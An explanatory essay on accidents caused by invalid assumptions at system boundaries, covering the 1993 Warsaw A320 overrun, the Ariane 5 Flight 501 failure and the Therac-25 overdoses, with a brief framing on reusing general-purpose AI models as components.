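# Accidents caused by invalid assumptions at system boundaries, from Ariane 5 to the 737 MAX, and what they imply for reusing general-purpose AI models

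## How a component can work as specified and still cause an accident

An accident can happen without any part breaking, when a component works as designed but its designers made a false assumption about its surroundings. Such accidents have involved rockets, medical machines and airliners, and several happened after engineers reused a part that had worked well in another product. The same problem now arises with general-purpose AI models, which a developer trains once and other companies build into products the developer may never see.

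*What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) describes a door lock that opens when someone types a valid password. The lock works in an office, where people remember their passwords and keep them to themselves, but fails in a care home for the elderly, where residents share their passwords because they can never remember them.

The lock is a *component*, a part built or bought separately and placed in a larger system (safety standards also call it an "element" or "item"). Its *operating environment* is everything outside it that affects it or that it affects, including the residents. The *integrator* is whoever fits the lock to the care home's front door and is responsible for the result. If the manufacturer's safety analysis covers the keypad, the software and the bolt but takes people's habits as given, the *system boundary* is the line between the lock and the people. "Users keep their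 passwords secret" is an *assumption of use*, a condition on the environment that must hold for the manufacturer's claims about the lock to be true. A door that opens for anyone who has overheard the code is a *hazard*, a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Here the condition is that a thief turns up, which doesn't happen on most nights.

### Requirement, specification and assumption

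The lock needs an assumption because the care home wants to admit only authorised people, but a keypad can sense only key presses. A machine's purpose nearly always concerns things it cannot detect directly, so the designer has to find something it can detect and assume that the two are linked.

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson, who worked on formal methods for software, gave this arrangement a precise form in *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997). The University of Waterloo's *Terminology* reproduces their definitions for students. A requirement, R, expresses what the customer wants to be true. A specification, S, is a property that a builder can implement directly and that helps to satisfy the requirement. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption, K, describes the environment as it is without the machine or in spite of it. The relation between them is

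K, S ⊢ R

where the sign ⊢ means that what stands on the right follows logically from what stands on the left. For the lock:

- R: the door opens for authorised people and for nobody else.
- S: the door opens when someone enters a valid password, and otherwise stays shut.
- K: authorised people can always enter a valid password, and nobody else can.

The care home's lock meets its specification every time, opening only for the correct code. But the home also assumes that everyone who should get in knows the code and that no one else does, and both parts of this assumption are false. A visitor who has heard the code gets in, and a resident who has forgotten it stays outside.

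S and R both describe what people want, and good workmanship can make S true. K is a claim about the world. Building the lock carefully won't make K true, and testing the lock against its specification won't reveal that K is false. Easterbrook puts the question of whether K is true under validation (did the designers understand the world correctly?), which is separate from verification (does the solution solve the problem as they stated it?).

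K is also easy to lose because programmers can work without it. *The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997) defines a specification as giving the programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. This lets a programmer write lock software without ever visiting a care home. It also lets someone copy the finished component and its specification into another product, leaving behind the reasons for thinking that the specification was the right one.

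People who buy and combine components often meet the same relation in what engineers call assume-guarantee form. If K and S together imply R, then S alone implies "if K, then R". Write A for the assumptions and G for what the component guarantees, and the claim that comes with the component is

A ⇒ G

In logic an if-then statement counts as true whenever its first half is false. So a lock in a care home breaks no promise when it lets a thief in, and its manufacturer can truthfully report that it works. The guarantee is simply empty there. To get any use out of it, someone has to show that the new environment, E, satisfies the assumptions:

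E ⊢ A

This duty falls on the integrator, because the component's developer may know nothing about E. The integrator can hardly carry it out unless the developer wrote A down, which Easterbrook gives as a reason for recording domain properties explicitly. Designers sometimes keep a design simple by assuming a property that they know people can violate. This is legitimate, but it restricts where anyone should use the product, and the next user needs to know about the restriction.

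### The Warsaw overrun

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard ran off the end of a runway at Warsaw and caught fire. The instructor captain, who was in the right-hand seat, and one passenger died, and 51 people were seriously injured. These figures come from the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994).

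An A320 uses ground spoilers, thrust reversers and wheel brakes to stop on a runway. Ground spoilers are panels on the wings that rise to destroy lift. This transfers the aircraft's weight to the landing gear and makes the wheel brakes more effective, according to an article in Airbus' safety magazine, *Safety First* (2010). Thrust reversers redirect the engines' thrust forwards. Spoilers and reversers are dangerous in the air, so the aircraft's computers kept them locked until sensors on the landing gear indicated a landing.

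| Device | Condition for it to work | Seconds from first wheel contact to effect at Warsaw |
|---|---|---|
| Ground spoilers | At least 6,300 kg on each main landing-gear leg, or wheel speed above 72 knots on both | 11 (fully extended) |
| Thrust reversers | At least 6,300 kg on each main leg | 14 (full reverse thrust) |
| Wheel brakes | Wheel speed on both main legs above 0.8 of a reference speed that a computer calculates | About 13 |

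(Elsewhere in their report the investigators put the threshold for the wheel brakes at 72 knots as well. The two passages don't agree.)

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind along the approach. Lufthansa's manual allowed up to 20 extra knots of airspeed in that case, and they added about 20. The control tower reported a moderate wind from ahead and to the right, so the pilot flying banked the aircraft slightly to the right to counter the crosswind. But a storm front was crossing the airfield, and the tower's wind data were out of date. By touchdown the tailwind component was about 18 knots, above the aircraft's limit of 10.

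The right main wheels touched down 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway. The pilots took this for a landing. They tried the wheel brakes, which did nothing, and had the reverser levers at full four seconds after the wheels touched. The left landing gear registered the ground only nine seconds after the right, 755 metres further on. Until then, the aircraft was moving so fast that its wings still carried much of its weight, and its bank kept the left wheels off the runway. The braking systems began to activate with 1,275 metres of runway left. Water on the runway weakened the braking, and the aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond.

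For the reversers, the requirement R is that they should be available when the aircraft is on the runway and at no other time. The specification S is that they become available when both main legs carry at least 6,300 kg. K, the assumption that connects the two, is that both legs carry that load when the aircraft is on the runway and at no other time. K was partly right, because an aircraft with that much weight on both legs is on the ground. But for nine seconds the aircraft was on the runway without that load on both legs, so the reversers were unavailable when R required them. The investigators found the aircraft serviceable, and nothing in their account suggests that the logic departed from Airbus's design.

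Atlee, Berry and colleagues (2020) teach the case in *Software Requirements Specification & Analysis* with a simpler K, that an aircraft is moving on the runway exactly when its wheels are turning. The reversers didn't work that way, since they depended on load alone. This K is closer to how the wheel brakes worked, which needed the wheels to spin up on a wet surface. The investigators thought the aircraft was aquaplaning, with its tyres riding on a film of water, probably from the start of the landing roll.

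Warsaw seems most instructive because two ordinary ways of coping with bad weather each made part of K false. Extra speed for wind shear kept weight off the wheels, and a bank against the crosswind kept it off one leg. The spoilers would have put weight on the wheels, but the logic held them back until the wheels were either carrying weight or spinning fast. The crew had no way to override it.

The Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, so software did not cause this accident by itself. The cockpit wind display showed the tailwind, and the crew could still have abandoned the landing and gone round. The commission then listed other factors that affected the crew's actions, including design features that limited the use of the brakes and a manual that did not tell pilots how to work out the longer landing distance at the higher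 speed. Two assumptions failed at once. The crew landed outside the 10-knot tailwind limit, a written assumption of use that they missed, and the landing did not meet the assumption built into the logic that both legs would be loaded promptly.

The investigators calculated that, at its average deceleration, the aircraft would have needed about 310 metres more runway than it had. It travelled 755 metres between the right leg's contact with the runway and the left's. This suggests that earlier braking could have prevented the overrun, but the comparison is rough because brakes work poorly while the wings still carry part of the aircraft's weight. The investigators placed most emphasis on the high ground speed and the late touchdown.

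A formal causal analysis by RVS, Peter Ladkin's research group at the University of Bielefeld, found factors that the investigators had mentioned in their text but left out of their list of causes. The embankment at Warsaw seems to be an obvious example. It stood on the runway's centreline, and it broke open the fuel tanks when the aircraft, going too fast to stop, hit it. The official airport publication did not describe the embankment. The investigators recommended that it should, but they did not include the embankment in their statement of causes.

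Atlee and colleagues list three options when K and S do not guarantee R: strengthen the specification, strengthen the assumptions and prove that they hold, or weaken the requirement with the customer's agreement. Airbus changed the specification. With a function called phased lift dumping, the spoilers partly extend when only one main leg is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse on at least one engine. The Australian regulator's directive, CASA's *Spoiler Phased Lift Dumping* (1997), dates the Airbus bulletin to January 1995. The French aviation authority made the change compulsory with DGAC's *Activation of the spoiler function "phased lift dumping" (PLD)* (1996). Airbus wrote in its magazine that the purpose was to extend the spoilers faster in crosswinds and on contaminated runways, conditions similar to those in the Warsaw accident.

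The new logic needs a weaker assumption than the old one, but designers can't keep loosening the conditions, because the lock-out is there to stop the spoilers from opening in the air. In the same article, Airbus described landings in which an aircraft bounced, the spoilers opened while it was back in the air, and it dropped 5 to 15 feet onto the runway. Spoiler extension during a bounce was the root cause of 15 to 20% of hard landings. Whatever the sensors measure, a designer has to accept a higher risk either that the spoilers will open in the air or that they will stay locked on the ground.

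### Reliability and safety

*Reliability* is how dependably a component meets its specification. *Safety* is the avoidance of harm in the whole system, people and surroundings included. The relation between K, S and R shows how far apart they can be. If K and S together guarantee R, then R can fail only when K or S fails, and so

P(R fails) ≤ P(S fails) + P(K fails)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a braking computer departs from its specification once in a hundred million landings, while the specification's assumption about the landing gear is false once in a hundred thousand. Together, these problems occur about once in a hundred thousand landings, and making the computer a thousand times more reliable would barely change that rate. At Warsaw, a more reliable computer would have kept the reversers locked for the same nine seconds.

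Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, apply to AI the old safety engineering point that a component can work as specified and still cause an accident. They argue that a model's benchmark scores, including those for safety or alignment, are properties of a component. Such properties are, in their view, necessary for responsible design but do not establish safety by themselves. This follows directly from the older point. Their remedy is harder to apply, because they define an AI system so broadly that it includes procurement, institutional incentives and "political-economic forces", and nobody can analyse all of that before releasing a product. Any real analysis has to leave some factors out and rely on assumptions about them.

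People also draw the boundary of a system in different places without noticing. Zave and Jackson (1995) avoided the word "system" because it can mean the machine alone, the machine and the part of the environment it directly interacts with, or the machine, its users and the whole environment. In the case of the A320's braking logic, "the system worked" is true if "system" means the machine alone, but false if it includes the users and the whole environment.

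The A320 at Warsaw was on an ordinary passenger flight, the job it was designed for, and the assumption that failed concerned the meaning of a sensor reading. Reuse adds another way to go wrong, because an assumption that was true in the old setting may go unchecked in the new one. With the Ariane 5 rocket, the assumption concerned the range of inputs a component would receive, which engineers can check by comparing numbers. With the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, it concerned protection that other equipment had supplied, and checking it requires knowing what the old equipment did. With the Boeing 737 MAX, it concerned how pilots would respond to a malfunction, which engineers can't look up in a drawing or parts list.

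## Ariane 5: an input range inherited from Ariane 4

Ariane 5 is a European satellite launcher. On 4 June 1996, its first flight, Flight 501, took off from Kourou in French Guiana, veered off its path and broke up after about half a minute. Furniss reported in *Flight International* that four scientific satellites worth more than $500 million were lost with it. The European Space Agency (ESA) and the French space agency, CNES, appointed an Inquiry Board under the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, which finished its work in under seven weeks. Its report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traced the failure to one number that was too large for the 16 bits of memory set aside for it. The number came from a navigation unit that the project had taken almost unchanged from an older rocket, Ariane 4.

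### From an oversized number to a broken rocket

The Board called the inertial reference system the SRI, its French abbreviation. An SRI uses laser gyroscopes and accelerometers to measure which way the rocket is pointing and how it is moving. Its own computer turns the measurements into angles and velocities and sends them to the rocket's main computer, which steers by swivelling the nozzles of two solid-fuel boosters and the main engine. Ariane 5 carried two SRIs with identical hardware and software. One was active, while the other ran alongside it as a standby that the main computer would switch to if the active unit failed.

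Before launch, an SRI's alignment software uses gravity to find which way is down and the Earth's rotation to find which way is north. It assumes that the rocket is standing still at a known place. After lift-off this assumption is false, so the software treats the rocket's real movements as sensor errors and its results are meaningless. On both Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, the software still ran for about 40 seconds of flight.

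One of its results was the horizontal bias, or BH, an indicator of how precise the alignment is, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the unit senses. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format with room for enormous values, and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. Sixteen bits can represent 2¹⁶ = 65,536 different whole numbers. Half of these are negative, so the range is

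−32,768 ≤ n ≤ 2¹⁵ − 1 = 32,767

On Ariane 4, BH could not exceed its upper limit in the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 accelerated harder at the start and followed a different path, so its horizontal velocity built up five times as fast.

The table gives the sequence of events in seconds from H0, the command to ignite the main engine.

| Seconds from H0 | Event |
|---|---|
| −3 | The SRIs enter flight mode, with the alignment software set to run for another 50 seconds |
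| About 7 | Lift-off |
| 36.7 | BH exceeds the limit in the standby SRI, the conversion fails and the unit's processor shuts down |
| About 0.05 later | The active SRI shuts down for the same reason |
| Just afterwards | The main computer swings the booster nozzles, and then the main engine's nozzle, to their extreme positions |
| 39 | The rocket, at more than 20 degrees to the airflow, starts to break up, and its self-destruct system fires |

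The conversion failed about ten seconds before the alignment software was due to stop. The failure raised an exception, a signal that a program has met a condition it can't process normally. The active SRI shut down and sent out a diagnostic pattern, a code describing its own failure. The main computer had no working standby to switch to, and it read the pattern as flight data. It calculated that the rocket had swung off course and steered hard to correct a deviation that had not happened.

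Nobody seriously disputes this sequence. Searchers recovered both SRIs from the swamp and savanna near the launch pad, and investigators retrieved details of the failure from the units' memory. They also reproduced the failure by running the SRI software on a computer with the trajectory of flight 501.

Like the A320's braking computers at Warsaw, the SRI did what its specification required. But the specification left out an assumption of use, that BH would stay within 16 bits for as long as the alignment software ran. This was true on Ariane 4 but not on Ariane 5. The alignment software also assumed that the rocket was standing still. That had been false for some 40 seconds of every Ariane 4 flight with this type of unit, but it did no harm because BH stayed small enough to convert. None of the 57 successful Ariane 4 launches that Furniss counted with the unit could have revealed the problem.

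### Why the conversion had no protection

The designers considered adding a check to the conversion, but checks use computing capacity, and their target was to use no more than 80% of the capacity of the SRI's computer. They examined every operation that could raise an exception and found that conversions of seven variables were at risk. They protected four. They left the other three, including BH, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

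The reasoning was wrong for BH. Lions reported no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The Board concluded that the designers had not analysed or fully understood what values BH could take if the alignment software ran after lift-off. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the SRI's requirements and specification, so the unit's supplier, the French company Sextant Avionique, worked from a specification that did not indicate that Ariane 5 would build up speed faster than Ariane 4.

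Partners at several contractual levels had agreed on which variables to protect, but the source code did not mention their reasons. The Board thought the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from outside reviewers, though nobody had intended this. Leveson's *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents* compared several losses and found diffuse responsibility and poor information flow in all of them, and the decisions about BH fit that description well.

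The alignment software ran after lift-off because of a requirement more than ten years old. On Ariane 4, the SRI entered flight mode 9 seconds before the planned launch, and 5 seconds before launch the rocket began procedures that take several hours to reset. If controllers had to stop the countdown between those two points, they would want to restart it quickly enough to use a short launch window, but a normal alignment takes 45 minutes or more. So engineers kept the alignment running for 50 seconds after flight mode began, long enough for the ground equipment to take back full control. Controllers used this feature once, on Flight 33 in 1989.

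Ariane 5 has a different launch sequence and does not need the feature, but the project kept it for commonality between the two rockets. The Board presumed that people had thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. That concern was reasonable because any change can introduce new errors, but the same code behaved differently in a faster rocket.

Colin O'Halloran, a member of the Board, later published more of the history, and *Ariane notes* (Ladkin, 2005) summarised it for a mailing list on safety-critical systems. Ariane 4 had originally used mechanical gyroscopes, and the Board's best guess was that the calculation that overflowed had been meant for those. When engineers changed to laser gyroscopes, they rewrote the software in the programming language Ada but kept the old requirement. Ladkin concluded that flight 501 had reused requirements but no software. That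 seems only half right, because the rewriting took place between two generations of Ariane 4 equipment, and the Board described the SRI's design as practically the same on Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, "particularly as regards the software". The engineers first reused a requirement and later reused the program they had written to meet it.

### Why the second unit gave no protection

Duplicate units protect against breakdowns that strike at random. If each SRI has an independent probability *p* of breaking down in flight, the probability that both do is *p*². With an invented figure of one in a thousand for *p*, that is one in a million. But a design fault is present in every copy. If *d* is the probability that flight conditions trigger it, then for small values

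P(both units fail) ≈ *p*² + *d*

A third identical unit would reduce *p*² to *p*³ and leave *d* unchanged. On Ariane 5, *d* was close to 1 because the planned trajectory took BH past the limit in both units at nearly the same moment. This was a *common-cause failure*, in which a single cause disables several units that were supposed to back each other up.

The SRI's specification required the unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The unit could not usefully restart, because a rocket's attitude is too hard to recalculate in flight. Shutting down is reasonable if an exception means broken hardware and a working backup can take over. The Lions Board attributed the rule to the Ariane programme's habit of addressing only random hardware failures, and to a belief that software is correct until shown to be at fault.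 The Board thought software should be presumed faulty until shown to be correct. On flight 501 the rule shut down both units because of a number that had no purpose in flight, although neither unit had a hardware fault. Both could have continued to supply their best estimates of the rocket's attitude, and the Board recommended that no sensor ever be allowed to stop sending its best estimates.

Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at the French research institute INRIA, thought that the Board had still been too kind to the design. Le Lann (1996), in *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, objected to its description of the redundancy as "considerable", since two identical units are the weakest kind there is. For units that may send out wrong data instead of falling silent, he gave the condition

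*n* > 2*f*

where *n* is the number of units and *f* the number that may fail. With three units, for example, two good ones can outvote a bad one. He accepted that extra copies would not have saved flight 501, because all of them would have gone wrong together. In his view, designers should either prove that a design is free of faults or use units that differ from one another.

Two independently designed units might not have prevented the failure either, because both teams would have worked from the same specification. It left out the trajectory, so both could have decided that 16 bits was enough.

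Le Lann also pointed out that the designers implicitly assumed a failed SRI would go silent, so they gave the main computer no separate way to handle error messages. Correcting this would not have saved the rocket, because by then it had no source of attitude data left.

### How testing missed the fault

The supplier rigorously tested the SRI under environmental conditions harsher than those expected on Ariane 5, but nobody ran the unit through Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory. A test bench can't reproduce the acceleration of a launch, but engineers can feed simulated accelerometer signals into the unit while a turntable rotates it. According to the Lions report, this test would have exposed the failure. The main reason nobody did it was that the specification didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory.

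Engineers had another opportunity to find the error when they ran many closed-loop simulations of the whole flight at the main contractor's simulation facility. In these simulations, the main computer's steering commands changed the simulated flight, which in turn determined the computer's next inputs. The simulations covered the normal Ariane 5 trajectory and a range of degraded ones. They included many pieces of equipment but used software models in place of the two SRIs. Engineers used the real SRIs only in separate tests of wiring and basic communication.

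The project had originally planned to put real SRIs in the loop and feed them simulated sensor signals. It dropped the plan in 1992, for four reasons:

- The SRIs should count as fully qualified from the tests on the equipment itself.
- The facility's electronics could not produce test signals as precise as the navigation software needed.
- Engineers can simulate equipment failures only with a model.
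- The SRI worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which would complicate the connection and could reduce precision further.

The Board accepted all four reasons as technically valid but still thought the decision risky. A system test is meant to check the whole system for its particular application, and the project had relied on the unit's separate qualification and its earlier use on Ariane 4. The Board thought a less accurate simulation that included the real unit would clearly have been better. The first reason looks weakest in hindsight, because the unit's own tests did not include the Ariane 5 trajectory, which was simulated only without the unit.

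The project manager for the lost satellites told Furniss more bluntly that management had refused to approve a system test when it chose the Ariane 4 equipment. The Board recorded only the technical reasons. The two accounts are compatible, but the public record doesn't show how much cost or schedule mattered.

The Board also criticized the SRI's system specification for omitting the restrictions on use that followed from the way its designers had built it, a criticism that applies to any reused component. Lions wrote that declaring such restrictions "should be mandatory for every mission-critical device" and would have helped to identify the mismatch with Ariane 5's trajectory.

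This seems right, because the necessary entry was simple: BH must not exceed 32,767 (or the equivalent in physical units). Anyone who could read the code could have written it without knowing anything about Ariane 5. The designers had already done the hard part by identifying the three conversions they would leave unprotected. It is less certain that they would have listed those three, because they thought BH had a large margin, and people tend to leave out limits they never expect to reach.

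### The dispute over the cause

The Board formally blamed "specification and design errors in the software of the inertial reference system". Computer scientists argued about that conclusion for years because it bears on who should have prevented the accident and how.

Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Design by Contract*, argued that the project had reused a piece of software without a precise specification attached to it. Bertrand Meyer's company developed the programming language Eiffel, in which programmers write such specifications, called contracts, into the code. A contract has preconditions, which must be true before a routine runs, postconditions, which the routine guarantees afterwards, and invariants, which must stay true throughout. For the conversion of BH they proposed the precondition

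horizontal_bias ≤ Maximum_bias

They argued that any competent test team would then have checked whether every use of the routine met the precondition, and would have found that Ariane 5's use did not. They thought this would "probably" have prevented the crash.

They reached this diagnosis by ruling out management, the programming language, the design, the implementation and the testing, but parts of that argument conflict with the Board's findings. They wrote that the analysis of BH had been right for Ariane 4. Its conclusion was true for Ariane 4, but more by luck than by analysis, because the Board found that nobody had worked out what BH would do after lift-off. They excused the testing because tests can never prove the absence of errors, which is true in general, but the Board had described a practical ground test that would have found this one.

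Jézéquel and Meyer also wrote that the exception crashed the onboard computers, but the main computer kept running and steered the rocket off course. The SRIs stopped because their specification required them to shut down on any exception. A precondition checked in flight raises an exception when it is false, so it would also have shut the SRI down. The proposed contract could therefore have helped only on the ground, as something for people to read or test against. (Jézéquel and Meyer expected that the project would have turned the checks off in flight anyway, to save processor time.)

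Ken Garlington, who wrote flight-control software at Lockheed Martin, doubted that it would have helped there either. His *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* (1997) lists what would have had to go right. The programmers would have had to write the precondition despite thinking an overflow improbable, and write it correctly. Reviewers with the right expertise would then have had to read the code, give this precondition enough attention among many others, and have the information to judge it.

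He used the proposed precondition to show how easily people get preconditions wrong. It took an integer as input, but the failure occurred during the conversion *to* an integer, so the rocket would have been lost before anything checked the condition. This objection applies only to the version that Jézéquel and Meyer put on the web, because the printed article has a floating-point input. He also complained that the precondition sets no lower limit, although a large negative number would overflow too. This complaint applies to both versions.

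Garlington's most damaging point was that the supplier's specification left out the trajectory, so a reviewer there could not have told whether Ariane 5 would satisfy even a perfect precondition. A reviewer at the main contractor would have had the data, but the main contractor had taken part in the decision to omit it. Turning the checks on during tests would not have helped either, because no test took the real SRI through the flight. The Board's findings support each of these facts. Garlington thought an integrated test would have caught the problem without any change to the code, and the Board agreed that it could have.

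He goes too far in treating the written limit as nearly worthless. The Board thought that declaring the limits would have helped, and a written number at least gives someone who knows the trajectory a reason to check it against the limit. In a 1998 article, Ladkin classified the failure as a requirements error and called Jézéquel and Meyer's argument fundamentally mistaken, but he agreed with them that documenting assumptions about the range of data is good practice. In a reply on a web page where he also posted comments by the Ada advocate Robert Dewar, Jézéquel conceded that contracts are neither sufficient nor strictly necessary, but he did consider it necessary to check a component's specification before reusing it in a new setting.

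*The Failure of the Satellite launcher Ariane 4.5*, by Le Lann, argues that software was not to blame. The maximum value of BH depends on how fast the rocket moves sideways, which is determined by physics and the launcher's design. Le Lann imagined the same conversion built as an electronic circuit, also with a 16-bit result. Flight 501 would have failed in the same way, and the Board would have had to call it a hardware error. He attributed the accident to one cause, that nobody had specified that Ariane 5 needs no alignment after lift-off. Only an engineer responsible for the whole launcher could have known this. His title refers to the imaginary rocket, halfway between Ariane 4 and Ariane 5, that the software suited. RVS's *The Ariane 5 Failure*, an overview of the debate, calls his argument compelling.

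Much of the Board's evidence fits Le Lann's diagnosis better than it fits the Board's formal conclusion. The supplier followed the shutdown requirement in its specification, and that specification lacked the trajectory data because the partners had agreed to omit it. The Board's 14 recommendations included adding trajectory data to specifications and test requirements and giving the partners clearer lines of authority.

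Le Lann's 1996 paper wrongly states that BH determines the commands to the nozzles. The Board described BH as an indicator of alignment precision, produced by a function with no purpose after lift-off. If BH had steered the rocket, switching the alignment off would have been dangerous. His argument for a single cause also fails. Switching off the alignment would have prevented the accident, but so would protecting the conversion or letting the SRIs carry on after the exception. Even if an omission came first in the chain of causes, it was not the only one that mattered. The designers who sorted the seven variables were also less helpless than he suggested. They had listed the size of BH as a risk, so they knew it mattered and could have asked how large it would get.

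The disagreement is narrower than it seems. Jézéquel and Meyer focused on getting the component's assumption written down, and Garlington and Le Lann on whether the person reading it would know enough about the new environment. On Ariane 5, nobody compared the limit in the SRI's code with the trajectory in the launcher's design data.

The agencies could act without settling the argument. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) announced that the project would switch off the alignment after lift-off, stop the SRI from shutting down its processor on a fault, run real trajectories through the unit's electronics and use real equipment in system tests wherever possible. It also promised that equipment suppliers and the system's engineers would regularly exchange information, with suppliers explaining how their units behave, both normally and when they fail, and engineers explaining how the rocket would use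 those units in flight. Furniss put the cost of the new measures at up to $320 million. Le Lann noted that the alignment software was switched off after lift-off on the next two Ariane 5 flights, 502 and 503.

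## Therac-25: software reused after its hardware protection was removed

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients between June 1985 and January 1987. Its manufacturer, the state-owned Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), reused software from earlier machines on which separate hardware could stop the beam if the software failed. AECL left much of that hardware out of the Therac-25 and relied on software checks instead. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs what happened from government records, lawsuits and letters.

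### Two beams and one turntable

A medical linear accelerator produces a beam of high-energy electrons. The electrons can treat tumours near the surface directly, but for deeper ones the machine has to convert them into X-rays. The Therac-25 could do either. A rotating turntable moved the right equipment into the path of the beam, and it had three positions:

- In the electron position, scanning magnets spread the narrow beam over a wider area, which brought it down to a safe concentration.
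- In the X-ray position, the electrons struck a target that produced X-rays, and a cone-shaped filter made the X-ray beam uniform.
- In the field-light position, a mirror and a lamp showed where the beam would fall, so that staff could position the patient. No beam should come on in this position.

The filter absorbs so much radiation that X-ray treatment needs about 100 times the electron current that electron treatment needs. The turntable therefore had to be in the right position for the beam. If the machine produced the X-ray current with the turntable in either of the other positions, neither the target nor the filter would be in the way, and the patient would receive a huge dose.

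AECL had developed two earlier machines with a French company, CGR. The Therac-6 produced only X-rays, while the Therac-20 produced both X-rays and electron beams. Each was an existing CGR machine with a minicomputer added for convenience. The hardware could work without the computer and kept its standard interlocks, devices that block a dangerous action unless conditions are safe. The Therac-20 also had independent circuits that monitored the scanning of the electron beam.

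AECL developed the Therac-25 on its own and began selling it in late 1982. It designed the machine for computer control from the start, and decided not to duplicate all the existing safety hardware because the computer could monitor the machine. Leveson and Turner saw this as part of a wider trend of companies either deciding that hardware interlocks were not worth the expense or trusting software more than hardware.

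The new machine used the same type of computer and some of the same code. AECL told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that it had carried over the program's structure and certain subroutines from the Therac-6 around 1976. It also borrowed routines from the Therac-20 to handle electron mode. One programmer developed the software in assembly language over several years and apparently left very little documentation.

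### The six overdoses

AECL installed eleven Therac-25s, five in the United States and six in Canada. The table gives the doses in rads, an older unit of absorbed radiation. A typical single treatment is about 200 rads. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half of the people who receive it, but the overdoses hit much smaller areas.

| Date | Clinic | Estimated dose (rads) | Outcome | Software fault |
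|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, once or twice | Lost a breast and the use of an arm | Unknown |
| 26 July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer in November; would have needed a hip replacement | Unknown |
| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | No figure | Survived with minor disability and scarring | Unknown |
| 21 March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of complications five months later | Editing |
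| 11 April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died three weeks later | Editing |
| 17 January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of complications; also had terminal cancer | Counter |

The doses are rough estimates. When clinics simulated the faults, the results varied enormously because the software started the beam at very different pulse rates on different machines.

### The editing fault

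On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler prepared to give a man 180 rads of electrons. She typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip because most treatments used X-rays. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key several times to accept the other entries. The screen showed that the machine had verified the settings and the beam was ready, so she turned it on.

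The software consisted of several tasks that ran concurrently and shared variables in memory. Leveson and Turner explain the fault from a description that AECL gave the FDA:

1. When the operator entered "x", the software stored her choice in two bytes of memory, one for the beam settings and one for the turntable position.
2. The data-entry routine read the byte for the beam, loaded the X-ray settings and began to set the bending magnets, which took about 8 seconds.
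3. A delay routine ran several times during those 8 seconds and could detect edits. But it looked for them only while a flag (a stored yes-or-no value) was on, and it turned that flag off during its first run. The software missed any later edit.
4. The operator changed "x" to "e" and returned to the bottom of the screen before the magnets were ready. Another task read the byte for the turntable and moved it to the electron position.
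5. The data-entry routine finished with the magnets and found that the cursor had reached the bottom of the screen. It treated the entry as complete and did not run again, so the X-ray beam settings stayed in place.

The turntable was now set for electrons and the beam for X-rays, and the software appears not to have compared the two settings. Programmers call this kind of fault a *race condition* because the result depends on the order in which concurrent tasks finish.

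The machine stopped after a moment and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. It also showed that the patient had received only 6 of the 202 units the operator had requested. That figure was wrong because the ion chambers, which measured the dose, saturated under so intense a beam and read too low. The machine often stopped for harmless reasons, so she pressed "P" to proceed, and the beam struck the patient again as he was getting up to find help. She couldn't see or hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times what his doctors had prescribed, in less than a second and over an area about a centimetre across.

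AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day without reproducing the malfunction. The clinic put it back into service on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, with the same result. The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked through her keystrokes with her until they could produce Malfunction 54, which appeared only when they edited quickly. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it until Hager explained how fast to type.

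The software was safe only if operators took longer than about 8 seconds to correct an entry. Probably nobody stated this assumption, and it became less true as operators entered hundreds of prescriptions and learned to type quickly. AECL had also sped up entry by letting operators copy existing values with the return key, after they complained that entering a treatment plan took too long.

### The counter that rolled over

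A fault in a different part of the program caused the accident at Yakima on 17 January 1987. The patient was due to receive 86 rads in total. The operator turned the turntable to the field-light position to check the patient's alignment, then gave the "set" command, either with the hand control or at the console, to return it to the treatment position.

While the machine was being prepared, a set-up routine ran several hundred times. On each pass it added 1 to a counter. Another routine read the counter to decide whether to check the turntable. If the value was anything but zero, it checked the position and blocked the beam if the position was wrong. If the value was zero, it skipped the check. But the counter occupied a single byte, which can hold only 2⁸ = 256 values, from 0 to 255. Adding 1 to 255 brings it back to the start:

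255 + 1 ≡ 0 (mod 256)

The software therefore skipped the turntable check on every 256th pass. The operator's command coincided with one of these passes, and the software turned on the full 25-million-volt beam while the turntable was still in the field-light position, with no target in front of the beam and no magnets spreading it. The operator pressed "P" after the machine paused, so the patient probably received two doses of 4,000 to 5,000 rads.

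AECL corrected the fault by storing a fixed non-zero value on each pass instead of adding 1. The software only checked whether the value was zero, so counting had never been necessary.

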